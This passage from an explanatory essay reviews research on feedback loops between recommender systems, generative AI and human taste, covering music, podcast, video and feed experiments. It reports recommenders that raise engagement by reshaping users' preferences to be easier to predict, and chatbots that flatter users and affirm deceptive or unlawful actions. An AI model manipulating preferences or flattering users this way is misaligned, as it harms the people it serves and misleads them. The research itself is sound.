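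Knight shows that a curator can predict this curve perfectly and still fail if it is short-sighted. For example, a familiar style might give Ruth 6 points of enjoyment a month, while an unfamiliar one would give her 2 points in the first month, 4 in the second, 7 in the third and 8 in every month after that. Over three months the familiar style gives her more enjoyment, 18 points to 13, so a curator that runs a three-month test drops the unfamiliar one. Over a year the unfamiliar style would have given her more, 85 points to 72. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while people can take years or decades to develop a taste for a genre.

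Knight's main example is hip-hop. If an algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978, it might have tried some early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, measured low engagement and stopped promoting it. But human gatekeepers made much the same mistake. Black radio stations avoided hip-hop for years, and the genre grew anyway because it had started at block parties that didn't depend on them. The thought experiment works only if the algorithm controls all discovery, but most people still hear some music from friends, in films and at parties.

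A curator can also mistake familiarity for quality. Ruth gives slow choral music 3 out of 10 because she has hardly ever heard any. The curator records the 3 and rarely plays her that kind of music, and when it does, she gives it another 3. The curator's predictions are always right, but she might have given the music an 8 after hearing it regularly for a month. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable state in which the curator's beliefs are wrong but its own choices keep it from seeing the evidence against them.

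*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version of this trap called straddling. The curator plays a very good song until Ruth is sick of it, and plays a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. She would enjoy the good song again after a rest, but the curator has recorded it as low quality because she got bored of it. In Knight's proofs, the rate at which this kind of curator tries anything new eventually falls to zero.

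In 1,000 simulated trials, Knight found that moderate errors in the curator's predictions raised listeners' long-term enjoyment. The errors gave listeners a rest from their favourites and sometimes exposed them to an unfamiliar style often enough for them to start liking it. Large errors lowered enjoyment because the curator lost too much information about what listeners liked. Knight suggests that platforms evaluate recommendations over longer periods, track how familiar each listener is with each style, and deliberately explore more than seems worthwhile in a short test.

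Noise helps only if listeners put up with it. A real user who gets three strange songs in a row may skip them all or cancel her subscription. Better prediction also doesn't always concentrate what people consume. In an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users, described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better prediction moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones.

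Knight's real-world evidence is also weak. He points out that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film earned more than $700 million worldwide, and attributes this to overexposure. But box-office totals can't show whether audiences were tired of superheroes or the films had got worse.

### When the generator changes too

Knight's curator chooses from existing works. With generated content, the works that users choose can also become training data for the model that makes the next ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a generator and an audience that change each other in this way.

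In their model, the generator makes several types of item, and each type *x* has a share *p(x)* of its output. Each type also has a list of features, such as tone or subject. The users' taste is a list of weights on those features, and the reward *r(x)* measures how well an item's features match it. Users see K items at a time and pick one by this rule:

chance of picking x = e^(τ·r(x)) / (the sum of e^(τ·r) over all K items)

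Users pick almost at random when τ, the sharpness of choice, is near zero, and almost always take the best match when it is large. With two items, the choice formula is the same one that developers use to fit reward models in preference tuning.

The developers then retrain the generator on the items that users picked. They can mix in reference data, a fixed collection such as a library of human-made works. If η is the fraction of the training data that is synthetic, then

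new share of x = (1 − η) × (share of x in the reference data) + η × (old share of x) × H(x)

where H(x) shows how much users' choices favour x. A value of 1.2 means that x is 20% more common among the chosen items than in the generator's output. When users choose from a very large set, H(x) is e^(τ·r(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over everything the generator makes.

Finally, the users' taste moves towards whatever the retrained generator produces:

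new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × (average features of the new output)

Here β is the adaptation rate. When β is 0, taste never changes, and when β is 1, taste matches the latest output. This step assumes that people come to like whatever they see more of, so it includes the rising half of the upside-down U but leaves out boredom.

Wei and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the reference data. Without any, the system can settle into a state where the generator makes only one type of item and users want only that type, which could be any of them. If a type starts with a large enough share and users' taste is already close to it, it will drive out all the others, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". With enough reference data, the system always settles into the same state, wherever it starts.

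### A worked example

Suppose there are two types of item, A and B, that share no features. Users choose from very large sets, the sharpness of choice is 2, the adaptation rate is 0.5, and there is no reference data. The generator starts by making 60% A and 40% B. The users are neutral, with a weight of 0.5 on each type.

In round 1, users have no preference, so they pick A 60% of the time and its share stays the same. But seeing 60% A moves their taste from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), halfway to (0.6, 0.4). In round 2, the gap of 0.1 between their tastes for the two options multiplies the odds of A by e^(2 × 0.1), or 1.22. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.83, so A's share rises to 65%. That moves taste further towards A, so the next multiplier is 1.48.

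| Round | A's share with no reference data | A's share with 70% reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 84% | 51% |
| 5 | 94% | 50% |

If the users' taste had stayed neutral, A's share would have remained at 60%, so all of its growth comes from the change in taste. The starting taste matters too. If users had begun by wanting only B, A's share would have dropped to 17% after one round.

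The last column shows the same start when 70% of the training data is reference data, a fixed, even mix of A and B. In round 1, A's share is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60%, or 53%, and its lead then fades. With these settings, the even split eventually returns if at least half of the training data is reference data. At 40%, A's share settles at about 71%, as B's would have if B had started ahead.

The theorems cover much less than this calculation. In this example, the lock-in theorem applies only once A has more than 87.5% of the output and the users' taste is already close to A, and the run in the table doesn't meet both conditions until round 5. The theorem about reference data guarantees a single outcome only if synthetic items make up less than about 0.003% of the training data. Wei and colleagues say that their bounds are worst-case and that developers could use more synthetic data in practice.

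They also tested the theory on real generators with simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator made 10,000 pictures in ten categories, and the researchers trained it further on the 5,000 that the choice rule picked. When the simulated users started out wanting only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they started out wanting only cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories kept similar shares. A small language model trained on news stories behaved much the same way, with over 90% of its output about sport by round 10.

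These experiments provide limited evidence about how taste changes. The simulated users wanted airplanes from the start, and each round moved their taste only 1% of the way towards the generator's output. Airplanes took over mainly because users kept picking them. When the researchers raised that rate to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because the early output was still varied and drew users' taste away from airplanes for a while.

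### What could stop the lock-in?

People get bored, and some of them want to like things that other people don't. Both tendencies can go into the example as a penalty for being common, so that A's advantage each time users choose becomes

(taste for A − taste for B) − c × (share of A − share of B)

where c is how much users mind that something is everywhere. With c = 1.5 and no reference data, A's share runs 60, 45, 50, 49 and 49%, and neither type takes over. With c = 3 it runs 60, 31, 75, 17 and 87%, which looks more like fashion. One type still takes over if c is below 1. Lock-in therefore requires exposure to increase liking by more than popularity reduces it. Smith's experiment, in which seeing AI pictures three times barely changed how much people liked them, suggests that exposure may be a weak force, at least over a single sitting.

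Fresh human work can serve as reference data, but only if it stays independent of the generator. If songwriters start to copy whatever mix of styles is popular, their songs no longer pull the generator back towards an even split, and A takes over again, though more slowly. Fixed reference data also ties the output to a mix that somebody chose in advance, so a culture that really had come to prefer A would keep getting B.

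Reference data can also favour some categories over others. Wei and colleagues designed a method to find the cheapest mix that keeps chosen categories above a minimum share. In one test, the goal was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures. Their mix, which consisted almost entirely of those four categories, met this goal even when 67% of the training data was synthetic. An even mix of real photographs left all four below 8%, though only 50% of the training data was synthetic. They acknowledge that the same method could be used to filter out particular content.

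Rival platforms might also help. If each one learned only from its own users, different platforms could lock in different tastes, leaving each audience's tastes narrow but the culture as a whole fairly varied. In practice, generators often learn from one another's output, so more platforms don't guarantee more variety. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) modelled several generators connected in this way and found that the connections could strengthen, weaken or even reverse the effect of users' choices.

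Wei and colleagues' main model also gives the whole population a single taste, so it can't represent a minority who keep an unpopular style alive. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) ask why some national music markets stay diverse while others converge on formulas. They argue that no earlier model explains how exposure, social influence, gatekeepers and algorithms work together.

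### Making users easier to please

Knight's advice to evaluate recommendations over longer periods has a risk. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender system can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The title refers to the second method.

The same reasoning applies to a system that developers train to maximise engagement. Imagine that a news app shows Ruth 100 items a month and she clicks on 40 of them. If the app showed her only celebrity gossip, she would click on 30 in the first month. But that month would give her a taste for gossip, and she would click on 70 each month after that. A system that maximises clicks this month would therefore keep her current feed, but one that maximises clicks over a year would switch her to gossip, because she would click 800 times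 instead of 480.

The same arithmetic favoured the unfamiliar style in Knight's model. From clicks alone, a platform can't tell a listener who has learned to love hip-hop from a reader who has lost interest in everything but gossip. A longer horizon therefore helps people only if the platform measures something closer to what they value than clicks are.

A system doesn't necessarily act on every incentive it has. If developers reward a recommender only for the next click, it gets no credit for changing Ruth's future behaviour, and it normally won't learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the system doesn't act on it. They worry that developers could accidentally cause a system to act on a hidden incentive, for example through the common technique of population-based training. Developers train many copies of a system at once and regularly replace the worst performers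 with copies of the best. Even if every copy pursues only immediate reward, this selection can favour copies whose earlier actions happened to make their present task easier.

The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, while one that never does scores −0.5. However, an agent that considers only the current round should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training behaved this way, but when the researchers added selection among a large population, agents often learned to cooperate. This was worrying because cooperating in this game represents giving up a click today to get a more predictable user tomorrow.

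They then simulated a news site. Each time the recommender put an article in the top position, readers became more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the site less. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender made it accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so it may be hard to foresee by studying weak systems.

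The researchers had built the drift in readers' interests into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can speed up such drift, but it doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change. They proposed repeatedly moving each copy to a different group of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site. Developers could instead penalise changes in users' preferences, but they would then have to decide which changes are bad.

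### Becoming more alike without a change of taste

Recommender systems can make people's behaviour more alike even if nobody's taste changes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user picked one item she hadn't used before, based on how much she expected to like it and how high it was on her list. To be picked, an item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the one in first place.

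The researchers compared six recommenders, including one that ranked items by popularity, one that ranked them at random, and an ideal one that used everyone's true tastes. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had used by the number either had used. For example, two people who have each played ten songs, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33.

When the researchers trained each recommender once, users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. When they retrained each one every round, on choices its own earlier lists had influenced, users kept becoming more alike but did not enjoy their choices more. This happened with every recommender they compared with the ideal one, except the random one. Users who enjoyed their choices less tended to become more like their nearest neighbour.

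Chaney and colleagues conclude that the loop encourages users to consume a narrower range of items. But they measured only the overlap between users, which is evidence of homogenisation, not narrowing. They also suggest that a platform can partly correct for the influence of its own lists by using a record of what it showed each user. In a preliminary test, such a correction made users happier and less alike.

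Something similar can happen when people use AI to make things. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, give the example of a journalist who wants an article with a particular political slant. She can accept the AI's default article, which has an average slant, or spend time explaining what she wants. The AI combines her instructions with its default:

output = k × (her message) + (1 − k) × (the default), where k = V / (V + N)

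V is how much users' preferences vary, according to the AI's training data, and N is how vague the user's message is. Vaguer instructions give a smaller k and a result closer to the default. The user weighs the effort of explaining what she wants against how far the result would be from it. She can also write the article herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

In this model, people with common preferences accept the AI's default output, people with more unusual ones explain what they want, and those with the most unusual ones work without AI. In one set of simulations where everyone had to use AI, more than 60% of the outputs were the default. AI most changes the work of people with slight preferences, who would have written something a little different from the default, but not different enough to be worth explaining.

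Castro and colleagues proved that if everyone uses AI, the outputs vary less than the users' preferences do. They also simulated generations of AI, each learning from the outputs of the last. If V and N are both 1, k is 0.5, so the output lands halfway between the default and the message. If V falls to 0.25, the same message moves the output only 20% of the way from the default. More people then decide that explaining isn't worth the effort, so V falls again. The researchers call this a homogenisation "death spiral". In their simulations, outputs also gathered around a few points besides the default, because the AI treated a detailed message as a sign that the user belonged to the nearest cluster.

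The spiral stops if people can do the work themselves without too much effort. Once the AI's output becomes too uniform, people with unusual preferences stop using it. Their own work then puts variety back into the training data, the AI improves, and they return to it. In some simulations, variety rose and fell in cycles, and Castro and colleagues proved that it can't settle at zero. Making it easier to tell the AI what one wants also slows the spiral. Unlike Wei and colleagues' reference data, this fresh human work doesn't have to be planned, but people must remain able to work without AI.

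*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to users and then learn from what those users write next. As a result, people may count the same evidence twice. If a chatbot picked up a claim from people like Ruth, its agreement with her gives her little new reason to believe the claim, but it may well make her more confident.

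The researchers tested the hypothesis with simulated groups of language models and with records of people's use of GPT models. In the usage records, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different things.

### Loops without people

Some loops lose variety even if no human chooses anything. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described one, which they named model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Each model trains on the output of the one before, and rare things gradually disappear. If one in 1,000 of a model's songs is a sea shanty, and the next model trains on 1,000 of its songs, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a sea shanty. In that case, neither the new model nor its successors would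 have any examples to learn from. Keeping real data in the training set at every stage helps prevent this.

AI-generated content can become less varied even without retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a short text, the other model described it, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. The researchers ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each. However varied the starting texts were, the pictures converged on 12 common motifs that the researchers called "visual elevator music", such as stormy lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night.

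Neither model learned anything during these chains, so the convergence must come from what each model tends to draw, mention or leave out. Some of it may be a general effect of repeated copying. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported in 1932 that stories also became more conventional as they passed from person to person. A chain of people drawing and describing pictures would show how much of the convergence is specific to AI. Human users would also interrupt the process, since few people would keep asking for new versions of a picture that no longer showed what they wanted.

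AI systems can also make choices in people's place. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films from written descriptions. The models preferred the options with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. If developers use models like these as raters in preference tuning, or if people let AI assistants decide what they read, generated writing could become more common without anyone coming to like it more. Human boredom would slow this loop only if someone measured it and used it to change what the AI systems choose.

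## Do real recommender systems and chatbots create echo chambers?

In models of feedback loops, recommendations change what people choose, and platforms then learn from those choices. A platform can test both assumptions by giving randomly selected users different recommendations and comparing what they do. The clearest experiments are about podcasts and films, because researchers can count genres and titles more easily than they can decide which opinions are extreme.

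### Trying podcasts on Spotify

For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, an algorithm picked the ten podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that the personalised suggestions raised the number of people who tried a podcast by 36% and the number of podcast streams by 29%.

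The researchers then measured how varied each person's listening was across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime, using a standard formula called Shannon entropy:

variety = −(the sum of s × ln s over all categories)

Here s is the share of a person's podcast listening in a category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. An 80/20 split between comedy and true crime scores 0.50, and an even split scores 0.69.

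Among people who played at least one podcast, average variety was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. That comparison is slightly unfair because personalisation brought in extra listeners who may already have had narrower interests. So Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have tried a podcast either way, and found almost the same drop, 11.3%.

Meanwhile, listeners became less like one another. The distance between each person's mix of categories and their group's average mix was 6% greater with personalised suggestions. The experiment therefore found both narrowing and the opposite of homogenisation, as in the table of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev.

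Part of this result comes from the researchers' choice of comparison. People who all see the same ten popular podcasts will end up listening to similar things, so almost any personalised list would have made their listening less alike. The row of suggestions also disappeared once a person had played or followed a podcast, so the algorithm mainly influenced which podcast people tried first, and two weeks gave newcomers little time to find a second one.

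People in the personalised group also had slightly less varied listening (3.3% less) in parts of the app where Spotify had not changed the suggestions, such as search. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own. A more mundane explanation is that people found a podcast through the suggestions and later went back to it through their library.

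The researchers followed both groups until mid-July, and the differences between them quickly shrank or vanished after the experiment ended. Two weeks of personalised suggestions changed what people played, but it isn't clear that they changed people's taste.

### Narrower than what?

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied ordinary listening on a much larger scale, using about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. Each song was given an embedding, a list of 40 numbers that places songs close together if people often put them in the same playlists. A person's listening counted as diverse if the songs they played were far from the average of those songs. By this measure, alternating between funk and Gregorian chant is more diverse than alternating between two Beatles songs.

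For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more diverse than the music from radio stations and ready-made playlists. Users whose listening became more diverse over a year also moved away from recommended music. Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow taste, because people might put on an algorithmic station when they want an hour of similar songs to cook to, and use the search box when they feel curious.

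Anderson and colleagues also found that the diversity of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between measurements a year apart. This is little evidence against a feedback loop that steadily narrows taste, because the correlation would have been just as high if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about diverse listening. Among people who played similar amounts of music, those with diverse listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. But in a one-week experiment on 540,000 users of the free version, ranking songs by how well they matched a person's past listening instead of by popularity raised plays by 10% among people with broad tastes and by 26% among people with narrow ones. A platform that judged its algorithms by a week of plays would therefore have the strongest reason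 to recommend more of the same to the people whose listening was already narrowest, which is the short-sightedness Knight described.

Other studies compare people who use streaming services with people who don't, and find more variety in what the users consume. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listened to a larger range of music after they started using Spotify. After adjusting for this larger range, it also found that users' listening had become less alike. Both effects grew over time. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) matched users of streaming platforms with similar non-users in a 2018 French survey, and found that the users consumed more varied music, films and especially television. But matching can't account for every difference between the groups, and people who were already curious may have been more likely to subscribe.

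These findings are compatible with the podcast experiment. A subscription gives Ruth access to millions of songs, which can broaden her listening even if the algorithm steers her towards a small part of the catalogue. Older alternatives such as radio don't necessarily offer more variety. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with the playlists of popular French radio stations, and found that the stations were usually more repetitive, although they often played more songs by less popular artists. It also found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could have opposite effects on the diversity of listening, depending on the type of listener.

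Better algorithms may broaden what people watch. In the Netflix experiment that moved viewing away from the biggest hits, one group kept the algorithm as it stood in February 2025 while the other received 60 days of updates. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that people with the updated algorithm each played 1.2% more distinct titles and spent 0.37% more time watching. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, counted titles and not genres, so some of the extra titles may have been in genres people already watched.

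*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model of two million American Netflix users to estimate the effects of changing the recommendation algorithm. Going back to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending whatever is popular would reduce it by 12%. Both changes would also make viewing less diverse.

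The same model provides a rare estimate of how far recommendations "serve" taste. People who get a Netflix recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average person who doesn't. In the model, 51% of this gap exists because the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% is the boost that a recommendation would give with any viewer, and 42% is the extra boost it gives with the particular people Netflix chose. On these figures, the algorithm mostly finds receptive people. However, the model's estimates of people's tastes are based on what they have already watched, so it can't be used to separate the tastes they brought to Netflix from those that earlier recommendations gave them.

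The field evidence for narrowing is real but limited. Personalisation narrowed podcast listening while it was in place, compared with a list of popular podcasts. None of these studies shows an algorithm narrowing a person's taste year after year.

### The bedtime reminders that kept people awake

The podcast experiment could not have detected a full feedback loop. Spotify chose its suggestions from data collected before the experiment and didn't update them, so nothing people did during those two weeks could change the suggestions in the row. A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms did not interrupt the feedback loop, and it had unintended results.

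The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of its users whenever they were on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., until it had shown each person one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

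The reminders seem to have kept people up. Late-night use was 15% higher in the campaign group that week, although only 18% of the group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the others. Total use was 2% higher. The platform then stopped boosting the videos, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

People's feeds also stayed different. Over those eight weeks, gaming videos made up about 4.07% of the campaign group's recommendations instead of 3.92%, a relative increase of 3.9%, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. These changes are small, but the platform had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos it shows a typical user each day.

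Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been stuck in a trap similar to the one in Knight's model. It rarely showed some people celebrity videos, so it never learned that they would enjoy them. The reminders forced it to explore, and when people responded, it began to recommend celebrity videos and related entertainment more often.

Some details fit this explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than gaming. The algorithm also uses the time of day, so people who had started staying up later might have received different videos for that reason alone. The researchers estimate that people who saw a reminder because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use that week, which is a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds.

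Still, the platform assigned people at random, so the campaign almost certainly caused the lasting differences in use and feeds. This is good evidence that a brief change can keep affecting a real feedback loop for weeks. It isn't evidence of narrowing, because the study tracked the share of each category across the whole group rather than the variety of each person's viewing. If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, the loop corrected a mistake about what people liked.

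### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

Most public worry about recommendation algorithms concerns politics, and much of it is about YouTube. Critics claim that YouTube creates filter bubbles by recommending videos that match the viewer's politics. They also claim that it leads people down "rabbit holes" by recommending more and more extreme videos.

It's hard to test either claim by looking at what people watch, because a person with extreme views may watch extreme videos whatever YouTube recommends. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by using bots, programs that watched videos from logged-in accounts. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real people, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from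 it, so that YouTube would treat them as the same sort of viewer. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with longer far-right histories.

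These results are evidence against rabbit holes on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, when the researchers collected the histories. They provide little evidence about the period that first alarmed critics, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The real people's histories also weren't independent of YouTube's recommendations. Someone may have discovered a far-right channel through a recommendation in 2018 and gone straight to it ever since, and this method would count her visits as her own preference.

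Bots have no opinions, so studies that use them can't measure how recommendations change people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

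Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Regardless of the algorithm, people also watched about 4 to 5 percentage points more videos that agreed with them than they would have by picking at random.

Participants' opinions barely changed. The researchers scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment was large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos, and some saw a sequence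 that became steadily more extreme, which had no substantial effect on their attitudes either.

The opening video moderates saw affected their views, so the videos could persuade people, and inattention alone doesn't explain the weak results for recommendations. A slanted algorithm changes only some of the videos a person sees, and many people who end up watching one side's videos already agree with that side.

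A platform can also show everyone more of one side's views, unlike a filter bubble, which shows each side more of its own. During the 2024 US elections, bots on TikTok received more Republican than Democratic content overall, according to *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. If such a skew changed opinions, it could make people more alike.

### Longer experiments on Facebook and X

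Twenty-three minutes is a short time, though Liu and colleagues point out that persuasion experiments often last under two minutes. Experiments on real social media feeds have lasted much longer. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 people. After three months, they found no measurable change in eight kinds of attitude, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party.

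In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms, but three months later they were not significantly less polarised.

Both experiments took something away from people who had used these platforms for years. If a feed had already shaped their views, removing it for three months might not undo the effect. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests this concern is justified. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, such as which policies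 should be priorities. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect.

The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the researchers switched the ranking off. An algorithm can therefore have a lasting effect even if it uses only people's recent history, since it changes whom they follow. The ranked feed did not make people more hostile to the other party or change which party they identified with.

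Feed ranking can also affect how people feel about the other political party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed people's warmth towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those shown less hostile content felt warmer.

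The Facebook experiment removed posts based on which political side they came from, while Piccardi and colleagues moved posts based on how hostile they were. The tone of political content may matter more than whether it agrees with the reader. These experiments show that feeds can strongly affect what people see and slightly affect what they think. They provide little evidence that like-minded content alone pushes most users towards extremes.

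### Can one person and a chatbot form an echo chamber?

A feed contains posts by many people, so even a slanted one usually includes some disagreement. A conversation with a chatbot might include none, so a single agreeable chatbot could create an echo chamber for someone who relied on it heavily.

The way people ask questions can start an echo chamber. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people look into controversial topics using web search or a conversational system built on a language model. Those using the conversational system asked more questions that favoured what they already believed, and a version designed to agree with them made this worse. A full question to a chatbot has more room for an opinion than a few search keywords. If Ruth asks "Why is AI music ruining songwriting?", a chatbot that answers only the question will list reasons. The experiment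 used early systems, so the effect may be larger or smaller now.

The chatbot may also agree with her more than it should. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 AI models and human respondents reacted to things that people had done. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in this study affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If humans approved of an action 40% of the time, for example, the models would approve about 60% of the time.

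Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with someone else and less willing to repair it. Participants nevertheless preferred these answers and trusted the AI more. Suppose Ruth has argued with her bandmate about a missed rehearsal, and a sycophantic chatbot tells her she has every right to be angry, where a friend might point out that she never confirmed the time. She is then less likely to apologise and more likely to go back to the chatbot after the next argument.

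That would be a feedback loop involving a single user. It could also affect other users, because preference tuning rewards the responses raters choose, and people tend to choose responses that agree with them. But the experiments measured only what people intended to do, and someone who says she won't apologise may still do so later. Developers can also train against sycophancy, and Hopkins and colleagues note that leading developers have begun, unevenly, to study it and to add safeguards against unhealthy reliance.

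Evidence about longer use is harder to interpret. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

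The most direct evidence on opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments by Rathje and colleagues with over 3,000 people. Short conversations about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones highly biased. People who react this way are close to being in an echo chamber, because they have begun to treat agreement as a sign of neutrality.

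The researchers also separated two sycophantic chatbot behaviors, praising the user and presenting only facts that support her views. The one-sided facts made views more extreme, while the praise mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a chatbot could perhaps be friendly without making opinions more extreme, as long as it also mentioned facts on the other side.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

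Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked over 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, relative to that of a control group who talked to the model about something unrelated. The effect was just as strong two months later.

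This is a larger and longer-lasting change than most of the feed experiments found. One reason may be that a chatbot can respond to the exact argument a person finds convincing, whereas a video presents the same argument to everyone. Another may be that the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue, while people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues picked most of their videos themselves and could avoid some of those they disagreed with.

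The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when it has been told to disagree, but few people give their own chatbots that instruction. A chatbot with the opposite instruction might be equally able to strengthen a false belief. To be corrected, someone who believes a conspiracy theory also has to keep talking to a chatbot that tells her she is wrong. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred chatbots that agreed with them, so the people who most need correcting may well choose a chatbot that won't correct them.

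## Does using AI make people's writing and ideas more alike?

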